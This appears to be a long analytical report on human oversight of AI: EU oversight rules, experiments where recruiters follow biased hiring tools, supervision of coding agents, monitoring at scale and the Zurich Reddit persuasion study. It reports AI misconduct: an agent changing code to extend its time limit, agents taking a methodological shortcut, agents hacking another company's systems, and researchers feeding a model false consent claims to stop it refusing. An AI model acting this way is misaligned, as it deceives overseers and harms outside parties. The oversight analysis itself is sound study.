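The technical standard meant to turn Article 14 into specific requirements was also late. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting prEN 18229-1, which covers record-keeping and transparency as well as human oversight. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that in early 2026 the standard was still a confidential working draft and had not reached public enquiry, when outsiders can comment. The standards bodies were aiming for the last quarter of 2026 and had agreed to shorten the procedure for six of the most delayed drafts.

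Companies won't have to follow the standard, but once the EU has formally recognised it, a provider that does will be legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The drafters' choices will therefore strongly influence what providers do in practice. Most providers will supply a warning about automation bias if the standard requires one, but someone will have to run tests if it requires evidence that recruiters catch bad shortlists.

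### Professionals who were told that the system discriminated

In the summer of 2023, the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, ran one such test online with 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. It used a random forest, a statistical method that combines the results of many decision trees, rather than a language model.

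The researchers first recruited members of the public as "applicants", who added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they could return or keep money that someone had lent them. Each professional then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to, based on their gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. Professionals earned more if the person they chose had added up more numbers or returned more money.

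About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" system that took both into account, strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The researchers told this group that relying on the system could lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how each characteristic had affected the grade, including the points a man gained for his gender.

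The professionals followed the fair system no more often than the discriminatory one, and followed neither very closely. Even when one applicant had a much higher grade, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

The advice still changed who was successful. Professionals who decided alone somewhat favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair system and turned into a preference for men with the generic one. The generic system also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair system did not reduce nationality bias.

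Recruiters who mostly ignore a system can still pass on its bias. Suppose that recruiters working alone choose the woman in 520 of 1,000 pairs of one man and one woman. They then get a system that always prefers the man, copy it in one pair out of ten, and decide as before in the rest. They now choose the woman in 468 pairs. The company has gone from slightly favouring women to favouring men, even though each recruiter could truthfully say that she usually makes up her own mind.

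The payments rewarded professionals for following the discriminatory system and gave them no reason to resist it, since most would have earned more by following either system every time. This makes the experiment more like real hiring, where companies usually reward recruiters for finding productive staff. The "fair" system still used income, which can differ between men and women, so leaving out gender did not guarantee equal treatment.

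### The part played by company norms

After the experiment, the researchers interviewed 13 of the professionals and held workshops with them. These participants saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own idea of fairness, they put the company first. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation.

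This finding has been used more widely than its evidence justifies. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports that professionals often put company interests ahead of fairness, and the EDPS draws on the same finding to argue that an organisation's culture can undermine oversight. Neither mentions that the finding came from 13 volunteers. The experiment itself did not vary what companies wanted, so it can't show how much company norms matter.

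The idea is still plausible, and it fits Australia's Robodebt scheme, where targets discouraged staff from checking debt notices. It also exposes a weakness in Article 26. The Turin company can train its recruiter to understand the tool and give her full authority to override it, but if she believes her job is to find the sort of manager the company has always hired, she will use that authority to reproduce the company's preferences.

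### People who followed biased shortlists

An American experiment came closer to the Turin case, because it took its levels of bias from real language models. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues recruited 528 people in the United States through an online panel, without requiring recruitment experience. The participants screened CVs for 16 jobs, half high-status, such as nurse practitioner, and half low-status, such as housekeeper.

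For each job, participants had four minutes to choose three of five men for interview. Two of the men were white, and another two were both Black, both Hispanic or both Asian. All four were equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unsuitable, and including him helped hide the study's purpose and showed whether participants were paying attention. Names and membership of student and cultural associations indicated each man's race.

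Participants first chose candidates without recommendations. They then received three sets of recommendations in random order, which were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers generated these themselves rather than using a live model. They set the moderate level by measuring how often three language models preferred white candidates, and they also reversed the direction of the bias. Since participants usually chose three of the four qualified men, they had to favour one group by two to one.

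| Recommendations | Recommendations that favoured white men | Participants' choices that favoured white men |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white men | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white men | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards the other group | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced the recommendations almost exactly when the bias was moderate. They followed them slightly less closely when it was severe, with about 90 per cent of their choices favouring the group the system preferred. The figure was about 85 per cent for low-status jobs.

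The two-to-one rule makes these percentages exaggerate the effect on each candidate, but it was still large. Without recommendations, each qualified man had about a 75 per cent chance of an interview. The published figures imply that when the system severely favoured white men, a qualified white man's chance rose to about 95 per cent and that of an equally qualified man from the other group fell to about 55 per cent.

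Some participants were swayed by the recommendations even though they said afterwards that the recommendations were of low quality. When the recommendations for high-status jobs were severely biased towards the other group, these participants were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white men than they had been without recommendations. This result was exploratory, and participants' opinions of the advice may have changed while they used it. It suggests that the awareness called for in Article 14 may do little by itself.

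The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that bias fell by 13 per cent when participants began with a test of their unconscious associations, and suggests that companies might include such tests in training. None of the direct comparisons behind this result was statistically significant, so it is too uncertain for employers to rely on yet.

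The participants had no real vacancy to fill and nobody to answer to. The researchers also left out about a third of the 2,300 scenarios, some because participants had picked the unsuitable candidate and others because of an error in the recommendations. More importantly, the four main candidates were equally good, so following the advice did not make the choice worse. A sensible person with four minutes and no way to rank them might well let the system decide. That probably explains part of the difference from the European experiment, in which applicants differed in ways that professionals cared about.

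Real recruiters also face near-ties, and they can learn little about bias from a single shortlist. If a fair system picked two of the four qualified men at random, it would pick both white men one time in six. A recruiter who saw that result once would have no good reason to object. The chance of a fair system producing it for ten vacancies in a row is about one in 60 million, but a different recruiter might have handled each vacancy, in which case none of them would have seen the pattern.

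Somebody at the company therefore has to review many decisions together. The EU Policy Lab recommends continuously monitoring outcomes and giving decision-makers data on their own possible biases. The Turin company could compare the shares of women and men whom the tool shortlists, and then the shares whom its recruiters interview. Making the same comparison by race would be harder, because the GDPR restricts collecting data on ethnic origin.

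### Green's case against oversight rules

The researcher Ben Green had argued before either experiment that lawmakers were relying on human overseers without checking whether they could do the job. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 40 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. His argument has three steps:

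1. People are unable to do what the policies ask of them.
2. The policies therefore give false assurance. They make flawed algorithms look acceptable, and they let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm.
3. An agency should therefore have to justify in advance both its use of the algorithm and its plan for human oversight, with evidence that the oversight works. The public should then review and approve the justification before the agency adopts the algorithm.

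A good deal of evidence suggests that people struggle with the task. The professionals in the European experiment did not correct a system that they knew to be discriminatory, and Anthropic's testers refused fewer than one dangerous command in seven. *Humanwashing* cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. That comparison is demanding, because a recruiter could choose better with a tool than without it and still do worse than the tool by itself. Penda's clinicians made fewer errors when they had a model's advice, even though they often ignored it. The evidence supports the claim that overseers often fail, which is more modest than Green's claim.

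The claim about false assurance is harder to prove. Companies do use human review as a safeguard, and in a 2024 survey that Wilson, Sim and colleagues cite, only 21 per cent rejected applicants without it. But Green's argument holds only if the rules lead institutions to adopt systems they would otherwise have avoided or improved. Without such a rule, the Turin company might have bought the same tool and employed nobody to check it. To settle the question, researchers would have to compare what institutions buy in places with and without these rules.

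The call for justification in advance doesn't depend on that answer. If overseers often fail, the institution that wants to rely on them should show that they can succeed, because it chooses the tool, the staff and the workload, and the people it rejects can't run the test themselves. In Turin, the company would have to show that the ranking helps predict who will manage a warehouse well, and that its recruiters correct the ranking when it is wrong.

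Public approval is harder to transfer to a furniture company, which doesn't answer to voters as the government agencies Green wrote about do. The EDPS wants workers' representatives and affected communities to help design and introduce systems for hiring and managing staff. They could stand in for the public, though current employees don't necessarily share applicants' interests.

### What Laux and the EDPS would do instead

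Johann Laux, who helped draw the distinction between gates and switches, accepts that overseers may be incompetent or biased and tries to design institutions that allow for it. The EDPS summarises his 2023 paper on "institutionalised distrust", an idea from democratic theory. According to this idea, citizens can trust a government more when it has elections, courts and a free press, all designed on the assumption that officials will sometimes fail. Laux applies this idea to overseers through six principles.

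An organisation should justify its use of a system in a detailed report. Overseers such as auditors should serve limited terms so that they don't grow too close to the people they check. Several people should take part in decisions, and each body should have a narrow remit. People should be able to challenge the oversight in court. The organisation should also disclose how its oversight works, including any test results.

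The Turin company could follow most of this without a new law. It could publish its reasons for using the tool, have two recruiters judge borderline applicants, and bring in a different outside auditor every few years. These measures would help more against individual mistakes than against a preference that everyone in the company shares, since two recruiters with the same idea of a good manager will tend to reject the same people. The EDPS raises this problem, and Laux concedes that his proposal would not make AI risk-free.

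Laux and Green both want institutions to justify what they do, but Laux keeps human oversight central and adds checks on it, while Green would make institutional review the main safeguard. The EDPS partly agrees with both. Like Green, it holds that a human overseer can't make up for a defective system, and it supports institutional review, such as public evaluation and approval, before an organisation starts using a system. It would reject some systems outright, including tools that claim to read applicants' emotions. For other systems, it treats human oversight as one safeguard among several and wants common standards for measuring how well it works.

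The EDPS supervises the EU's own institutions, so its recommendations don't bind a private employer, but some would be easy to adopt. In baggage screening, software adds images of fictional weapons to real X-rays at unpredictable moments and then tells the operators what they missed. The furniture company could similarly insert an invented, well-qualified applicant whom the tool appears to have ranked too low, and count how often recruiters notice.

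The company could also have someone read a random sample of the 380 unsuccessful applications before it sends any rejections, and read more if the sample includes one that the tool wrongly excluded. If the tool had wrongly excluded 19 of the 380, a sample of 20 would include at least one of them about 65 per cent of the time.

Some errors would still get past the recruiter, the auditor and the sample. For instance, the tool might misread a foreign diploma, and the applicant who holds it would be most likely to recognise the mistake. The EDPS recommends giving such applicants an easy way to report errors and appeal. They can use it only if they know that software ranked them, and the AI Act will not require the company to tell them until December 2027.

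## Supervising agents that work for hours

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory for Data & Society, an American research institute. Biologists and computer scientists there give coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex ordinary research tasks, then study how the agents carried them out. The recruiter in Turin has one shortlist to judge, but an agent that analyses an experiment makes many choices before it produces anything a scientist would normally look at, and a bad early choice can spoil everything that follows.

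Passi and Singh attribute the trouble to what they call the goal-plan-execution gap. A user states a goal, the model turns it into a plan, and the agent carries out the plan using its tools, often revising it along the way. The agent can misread the goal, choose an unsuitable method or depart from a good plan. In 2024 the company Sakana AI tested an agent built to do research from the first idea to the written paper, and set a time limit on its experiments. When experiments ran over, the agent tried to change the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

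People can deal with this gap before, during or after the work. Passi and Singh use "steering" for the instructions and limits a user sets before the agent starts, "monitoring" for watching and intervening while it runs, and "auditing" for reconstructing what it did afterward. Like Sterz and colleagues, they argue that an overseer needs knowledge and control as well as a chance to step in. The agents they studied mostly offered ways to intervene, such as a pause button, but these are little use to an overseer who can't tell when to intervene.

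### A right answer from the wrong method

One of the laboratory's tasks used videos of fruit flies near a small light that switched on and off. Software had already estimated each fly's speed in every frame. To compare the flies' movement with the light on and off, the agent had to average each fly's speeds and then average across the group. It produced a tidy file, and its numbers fell within the team's passing range.

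When the team checked the agent's steps, they found that it had used a single fly to stand for all the others. That fly happened to be close to the average, and Ryo, the lead researcher, called the agent's result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". Suppose that three flies speed up by 2, 5 and 8 millimetres per second when the light comes on. The average is 5, and an agent that looked only at the middle fly would also report 5, while one that looked only at the first would report 2. Either result would hide how much the flies differ, which a scientist needs to know before claiming that the light has a reliable effect.

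The team found the fault by auditing the agent's procedure, which takes far longer than checking its answer. Passi and Singh cite a study of Magentic-One, a system of five agents that work together. Researchers asked it which two American cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a 7,230-word log that would take half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. Asking the agent to explain itself is quicker, but Passi and Singh warn that such explanations can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to spot.

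### Labels that slip by one frame

Ryo described another error that can leave a result looking sound. The agent's task was to label each moment of a walking fly's leg movement as "stance", with the leg on the ground, or "swing", with the leg in the air. One way is to calculate the leg's speed from its position, smooth out the noise and label the leg as swinging whenever the speed passes a threshold. The labels are meaningful only while the fly is walking, so the agent also had to align them with a second file that records when it walks.

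The programming language Python counts from zero, and MATLAB counts from one. If the agent moves data between them without adjusting for this, every label can shift by one frame. The code still runs without an error, and the graph looks plausible. The shift mislabels one frame each time the leg switches between stance and swing, so more frequent switches mean more wrong labels. If the leg switches every ten frames, a tenth of the labels are wrong.

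To check such an analysis quickly, Ryo looks at a graph of the fly's left and right front legs. The legs of a walking fly alternate, so one line should rise as the other falls. If they don't, something has gone wrong. Passi and Singh think that monitoring should rely on a few cues like this one instead of a scrolling log of everything the agent does. But this cue wouldn't reveal labels that had slipped by a frame, because the legs would still alternate. To catch that error, someone would have to suspect it and compare some labels with the video.

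The team also argued about how detailed the agents' prompts should be. A minimal prompt gave an agent the goal, the data and the form of the output. A maximal prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made functions. An instruction to average each fly separately would probably have prevented the proxy-fly error, but a scientist can only forbid a shortcut she foresees, and specifying every step means doing much of the work herself. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt, but the maximal prompt cost more to run.

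### How far one laboratory's evidence goes

The proxy fly shows that a correct answer doesn't prove a sound method, but not how often agents take such shortcuts, and Passi and Singh give no failure rate. The team was looking for failures, so it probably noticed more than most users would. It had also set well-defined tasks with known answers. In ordinary research nobody has a correct result to compare with, and faults may be more common and harder to find.

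The fieldwork is better evidence about auditing than about monitoring. The team ran the agents under set conditions and examined the outputs and logs afterwards. It didn't watch them continuously or try to follow an agent at full speed and decide whether to stop it. Studying a few agents closely in a laboratory also doesn't show what happens when a company runs thousands.

### More work than anyone can read

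Agents increasingly work for long stretches without a person. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that the longest uninterrupted runs of Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) cites a finding by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that Claude Mythos Preview could do tasks that would take a skilled person "at least" 16 hours, though an agent may finish them much sooner.

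Anthropic's study of its own staff, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), found that by August 2026 the agents that employees directed were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. It estimates that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees have turned instead to what Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work", such as building tools that show what the agents are doing. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs* reports that setting up, directing and supervising agents rose from 10 per cent of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22 per cent in spring 2026, though these figures don't measure the hours employees spent checking.

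*Anthropic redujo a la mitad la contratación de empleados jóvenes* (Infobae, 2026) reports that 20 per cent of respondents to a staff survey in April said their work had changed from doing tasks to managing Claudes. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the median employee spends 20 per cent more time in meetings than a year earlier.

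Business Today also reports that agents spend about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for a person. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that Wilmers and colleagues never discuss whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. The question also matters for oversight, because an agent can't do any harm while it waits for an answer, and a company that tries to reduce the waiting may do it by removing checks.

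### Reviewer hours and agent hours

In this invented example, the number of agents grows but the time for checking their work doesn't. A reviewer has two hours a day and needs five minutes to check an hour of an agent's work properly. Each agent works eight hours a day, so she can keep up with three agents. If her employer gives her more, she checks a random sample. One agent hour in 50 contains a serious fault, and she spots 80 per cent of the faults in the work she checks.

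| Agents | Agent hours a day | Share she can check | Serious faults in ten working days | Faults she misses |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 24 | 100% | 5 | 1 |
| 10 | 80 | 30% | 16 | 12 |
| 20 | 160 | 15% | 32 | 28 |

Going from three agents to ten roughly triples the work done, but about 12 times as many faults get past her. In general, if she has *T* minutes, the agents work *H* hours, each agent hour takes *m* minutes to check and she spots a share *c* of the faults in front of her, her overall catch rate is

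*cT* / (*Hm*)

whenever there is more work than she can check. To check everything from ten agents in two hours, she would have 90 seconds for each agent hour. To check it properly, she would need six hours and 40 minutes. At Anthropic's ratio of six agent hours to one employee hour, five minutes of checking per agent hour would take up half of everyone's working time.

More reliable agents would help. If only one agent hour in 500 contained a serious fault, ten agents would produce between one and two faults in ten days, and she would miss about one, as she did with three less reliable agents. But she would find a fault only about once in 26 working days, and Passi and Singh warn that people become complacent more easily when agents are highly reliable.

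Checking agents' work also reduces the time they save. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an Anthropic demonstration from April 2026 in which nine agents worked on a research problem for more than 800 hours in total. They closed 97 per cent of a gap in performance, compared with 23 per cent for two human researchers in a week. If each agent hour took five minutes to check, checking all the work would take about 67 hours, or most of a working week for both researchers. The better result may well justify that time, but only if somebody does the checking.

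### Fifty cases a week

Companies with thousands of agents use software to decide which of the agents' work people review. In September, Anthropic published a snapshot of its own arrangements in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* gives the figures. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor screened every action before it took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000. Another system analysed the agents' work afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reached a person.

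Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the later check flagged one or two transcripts in every 1,000. Together, the figures imply 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, so people saw at most about one in a million. If each case took an hour, two people could read all 50 with time to spare. The filters therefore limit this part of the system, rather than human attention, because people can't judge cases that the filters fail to flag.

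Anthropic could also give its reviewers some random transcripts, but a small sample would rarely include an uncommon fault. If the filters missed a fault that occurred in one transcript in 1,000, a weekly sample of 50 random transcripts would include an example in only about one week in 20. Planting known faults and counting how many the filters catch would be more informative. The number of blocked actions can't replace this test because it doesn't show how many dangerous actions went through. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies track how automation affects oversight as well as how fast it advances AI, because existing data come mainly from capability tests.

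### A week before OpenAI knew

Detection can also come too late to prevent anything. Ghaffary (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, mentions OpenAI's discovery that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the agents' actions to 11–13 July. OpenAI found on 20 July, a week after the actions ended, that its own agents were probably responsible.

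By then, nobody could intervene in what the agents had done over those three days. OpenAI could only contain them and audit their actions. A company in this position needs records that link outside events to its own agents, and someone with the authority to act on those records. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations settle both before they adopt an agent, including who can demand the logs and who can halt the work.

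### Whether supervising agents erodes skill

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents makes people worse at overseeing them, which would make hiring more reviewers less effective. In their view, an overseer needs to understand the task, follow what the agent is doing and question it, and people keep these abilities by using them. As the agent takes over the task, the overseer gets less practice, so she is less prepared for the rare failures in which she matters most. Passi also co-wrote the laboratory study, so the two works are not fully independent.

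Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If a company trains its agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents may learn to write confident summaries that discourage close reading. The researchers infer this risk from how companies train models and don't report a case of it happening.

The claim that skill declines over time leans heavily on older automation. Its main source is the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that automating a process leaves its operators with less practice and a harder job when something goes wrong. The evidence from language models mostly concerns something else:

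- Developers who supervised coding agents treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.
- ChatGPT users took fluent writing or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy.
- People who wrote essays with a language model showed reduced connectivity between parts of the brain.

The first two findings describe poor checking, which people might do from their first day with a system. The essay study measured people while they used the model, and writing an essay isn't supervision. Mitchell and colleagues also cite studies of sustained AI use as evidence that people lose skill and vigilance, but they don't describe what those studies measured. None of the language-model studies they describe tested the same overseers before and after months of working with agents.

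*The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, also argues that oversight weakens as machines take over the practice that people need, and its evidence has a similar gap. Its main figures come from flight simulators, where error rates were around 55 per cent even though pilots had the information needed to catch the error. That is evidence of automation bias, but a pilot can trust a machine too much without having lost any skill. Its example of a lawyer who reviews contracts for two years and loses her feel for them is hypothetical.

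In 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and conducted 53 interviews, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*. Some employees worried about losing the deeper skills they need to write and criticise code, though Anthropic also found that people were taking on work they would once have avoided. These reports are relevant because they come from people who supervise language models every day, but they record a fear of losing skill rather than a measured loss.

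The fall in red warnings at Penda is weak evidence for the opposite view, that people can learn from a model. But clinicians there did the task themselves first, whereas a developer often starts with the agent's finished code, and the order may matter a good deal. Researchers could test the effect on developers by assigning them to work with or without agents for six months, then asking both groups to find planted faults in the same agent's work.

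Mitchell and colleagues give two replies to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. The first is that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise as it works. This explains why overseeing an agent is harder, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to do it. The second reply, that agents are changing faster than people can adapt, is more persuasive, because what an overseer learns about one model's mistakes may not apply to the next.

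### Remedies that nobody has tested together

Mitchell and colleagues sort their proposals into six groups, some for the companies that build agents and others for the organisations that use them.

| Remedy | What it could mean for a person supervising a coding agent |
|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | She records her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation |
| Fewer, better decisions | The agent finishes a unit of work and shows her all the changes together |
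| Monitoring of the overseer | Her employer plants known errors and counts how many she finds |
| Training and practice | She regularly does the task without the agent |
| Workload | She takes enforced breaks and rotates with colleagues |
| Role design | She doesn't benefit from approving the agent's work |

They report no test of these measures together and call for others to evaluate them. Related ideas have had some testing elsewhere, such as traffic-light ratings of ChatGPT's advice to physicians. Planted errors would have to be realistic, because an overseer who has learned to spot planted errors like "highly trained squirrels" may still miss real ones like "proxy fly".

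Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that some of the measures have drawbacks. Users may dislike systems that make them think harder. Monitoring the overseer is also workplace surveillance, and an employer could use the data to judge her performance. If the employer rewarded her for spending longer on each review, she could leave the review window open without reading it.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that breaks, rotations, planted errors and audits keep working even when an overseer's judgement has declined. That is plausible for breaks, but an audit depends on the skill of the auditor, who may also spend her days supervising agents. Regular practice without the agent addresses the decline more directly. However, half a day a week is a tenth of working time, and an employer that bought agents to save time may not want to give that up.

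### Setting limits, inspecting and revising

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) proposes moving most of the overseer's work to before and after the agent acts. Its example is an agent that handles email for a woman who leads a research group. The agent sorts messages, drafts routine replies, arranges meetings and declines unimportant requests, dozens of times an hour. She might as well write the emails herself if she had to approve every action, but if she looked only at monthly totals, she could miss the harm done by a single message.

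Instead, she gives the agent what Baum and colleagues call a normative agenda, a set of rules, limits and values, and the conditions under which it must consult her. The agent works within this agenda, and she later inspects its logs and reasons and revises the agenda. Suppose she lets it decline meetings but requires it to pass on anything from a journalist and forbids it to share unpublished results. After a week, she finds that it has turned down a struggling student because his message looked like a routine request. She adds a rule that students always get a meeting or a personal reply, and checks the following week whether it worked.

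The agenda has to cover more than single actions. Baum and colleagues distinguish immediate reasons, such as the wish to schedule this meeting, from broader commitments, such as keeping the group's good standing with its collaborators. An agent could decline 40 invitations, each for a sensible reason, and leave the group with a reputation for being unfriendly. A manager might explain the broader aim to a human assistant and ask whether he understood, but with an agent she has to write it down in a form the agent can follow and she can check later.

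Nobody can foresee every situation, an objection Mitchell and colleagues raise themselves when they explain why testing beforehand isn't enough. Agents are useful because they can choose their own steps, so no one can list all the steps they might take. Ordinary users may not decide in advance even about the situations they can foresee. In Yan's study, people who could set standing rules chose to be asked later for most types of action.

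But a limit doesn't always have to describe the situation it prevents. A rule against sending anything outside the university without permission covers cases nobody has imagined. Such a broad rule also produces many requests for approval, and the research leader could soon be back to clicking yes. It also wouldn't have caught the proxy fly, because that agent stayed within its permissions and used a bad method.

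Inspecting and revising can make up for some lack of foresight, but only when somebody notices the mistake and the group can survive it once. The student can still have his meeting next week, but if the agent sends a journalist the group's unpublished results, a better rule won't undo the disclosure. For actions that can't be undone, it seems safer to refuse the agent access, or to require a person's approval and accept the delay.

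### Who answers for the limits

Baum and colleagues hold that the person who sets the agenda must answer for what the agent does, even if she wasn't at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions. Having to answer for the agent doesn't mean she deserves blame. Her duty also doesn't settle what the company that made the agent, or the university that bought it, owes to the people affected.

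Baum and colleagues distinguish failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection, and any of these could have caused the leak of the results. The research leader might never have mentioned confidentiality. She might have set a limit that the software turned into a rule about attachments only. The agent might have ignored a clear rule, or she might not have read a log showing that it had leaked something the week before. Responsibility seems to lie mainly with her, or with the university as deployer, if she left out the rule or neglected the log, and mainly with the provider if the software mistranslated the rule or the agent broke it.

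Even that division is too simple. The provider makes inspection impractical if the log runs to thousands of words for each task, and the university shares the fault if it gives her no time to read it. Drawing on Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone, Passi and Singh warn that users may take the blame for choices like these that others made. They want providers to make agents' work easy to trace and control, and deployers to give users time, training and authority.

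The EU's AI Act divides similar duties between providers and deployers, but only for high-risk systems, and an agent that answers a researcher's email probably isn't one. If it isn't, the contract would largely determine who has which duties. Passi and Singh advise deployers to insist on access to logs and a right to independent assessment before adopting an agent. Without the logs, the university might be unable to tell whether the research leader forgot the rule or the agent broke it.

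## The Zurich experiment on Reddit and its ethics committee

A research leader can set her own limits for an agent that answers her email, but someone outside her project should first judge whether she may test a language model on strangers. In April 2024, a faculty ethics committee at the University of Zurich considered a plan to let language models argue with people on Reddit, an American website made up of thousands of discussion forums.

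The researchers chose r/ChangeMyView, a forum with almost four million members. A member posts an opinion, others argue against it, and the member awards a "delta" to any reply that changes her view. From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers used accounts that posed as ordinary members to post arguments written by language models. They did not tell the members, the moderators, or Reddit. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports a total of 1,783 comments. The researchers' draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), released anonymously, reports replies to 1,061 posts.

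### How the researchers made the comments

Software assigned each post at random to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, another model first guessed the member's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from up to 100 of their earlier posts and comments. The third condition used a model trained on past replies that had won deltas. The models drafted 16 replies to each post, and another model chose the best through a knockout tournament.

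Many comments included an invented life story. *META*, by the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025), lists accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (Willison, 2025) highlights a prompt that forbade the models to lie about facts but let them make up a persona. That distinction is hard to defend. In an argument about sexual assault, a commenter's own experience counts as evidence, and readers would give it weight because they believed it had happened.

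The researchers also gave false information to the model that profiled the users. In a prompt that 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces, they told it that the users had "provided informed consent", which none of them had, and that it needn't worry about ethics or privacy. They presumably wanted to keep the model from refusing the task.

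### The effect they claimed

Members awarded deltas to 18 per cent of the personalised comments, 17 per cent of the generic ones and 9 per cent of those from the model trained on past replies. Human commenters earned deltas about 3 per cent of the time, so the researchers claimed that their models were three to six times as persuasive.

These figures leave out 583 deleted posts, more than half of the total. Even if every comment on those posts had failed, the models' success rate across all 1,061 posts would be between 4 and 8 per cent, still above the human figure. A more serious problem is that a delta may not mean much, because awarding one takes almost no effort and the researchers didn't check whether anyone still held the new view a month later.

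Profiling members was among the most intrusive parts of the experiment, but the personalised comments did only about one percentage point better than the generic ones, a gap that chance could easily explain. Outsiders can't analyse the results further because the researchers decided not to publish. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, they also permanently stopped using the data.

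### What the committee advised

The request to the committee described a project on whether AI could reduce polarisation in "value-based political discourse". One of its four studies would use conversational agents in online forums. The university told Retraction Watch that the committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and made three recommendations (*AI-Reddit study leader gets warning*, 2025).

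| What the committee advised | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| Justify the approach better | Unclear |
| Inform participants as much as possible | Told nobody on the forum until they had finished collecting data |
| Comply fully with the platform's rules | Broke the forum's ban on undisclosed AI and, according to a moderator, Reddit's rule against deceptive impersonation |

The third recommendation amounted to a refusal, because the forum banned undisclosed AI comments and no secret version of the study could have complied. But the committee's review was only advisory, and the researchers overruled it. The university describes the committee's opinions as recommendations that are "not legally binding" and holds researchers responsible for their own projects. The Atlantic's *The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen* (2025) adds that the committee has no power to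 reject a study.

The researchers nevertheless told the moderators that the university's review board had approved the study, and gave an approval number. Approval here apparently meant only that the committee had considered the plan and given its opinion, though most people who read that an ethics committee approved an experiment will assume the committee could have rejected it.

According to the CMV Mod Team, the researchers also changed the plan after approval, switching from the "values based arguments" the committee had authorised to personalised ones without consulting it again. The moderators were fierce critics of the study, but they had corresponded with the researchers and quote them directly. In one quoted passage, the researchers refer to a provision for group applications, which lets a team apply before it has worked out the details of each study. If the committee used that provision,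 its members may never have had the chance to object to the profiling or the invented rape victim.

### The complaint and the withdrawal

In March 2025, after collecting their data, the researchers disclosed the experiment to the moderators. The moderators complained to the university and asked for a public apology, an internal review and a recommendation against publication. The chair of the ethics committee replied that an investigation had taken place and that the lead researcher had received a formal warning. The committee had no legal authority to block publication. The university considered the risks "minimal" and said that suppressing the results would be disproportionate to their importance.

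The committee was badly placed to judge this complaint because part of it concerned the committee's own review. The university later promised that the relevant authorities would look into the case and how its committees assess projects.

On 26 April the moderators told the forum's members what had happened. Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands against the university and the researchers. By 29 April the university was telling journalists that the researchers had decided, of their own accord, not to publish. The researchers later apologised to the forum. The ethics committee had no authority to prevent publication, but three days of public anger had done so. The anger also harmed the researchers, one of whom told a colleague that they were getting dozens of death threats.

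### Whether a person read each comment

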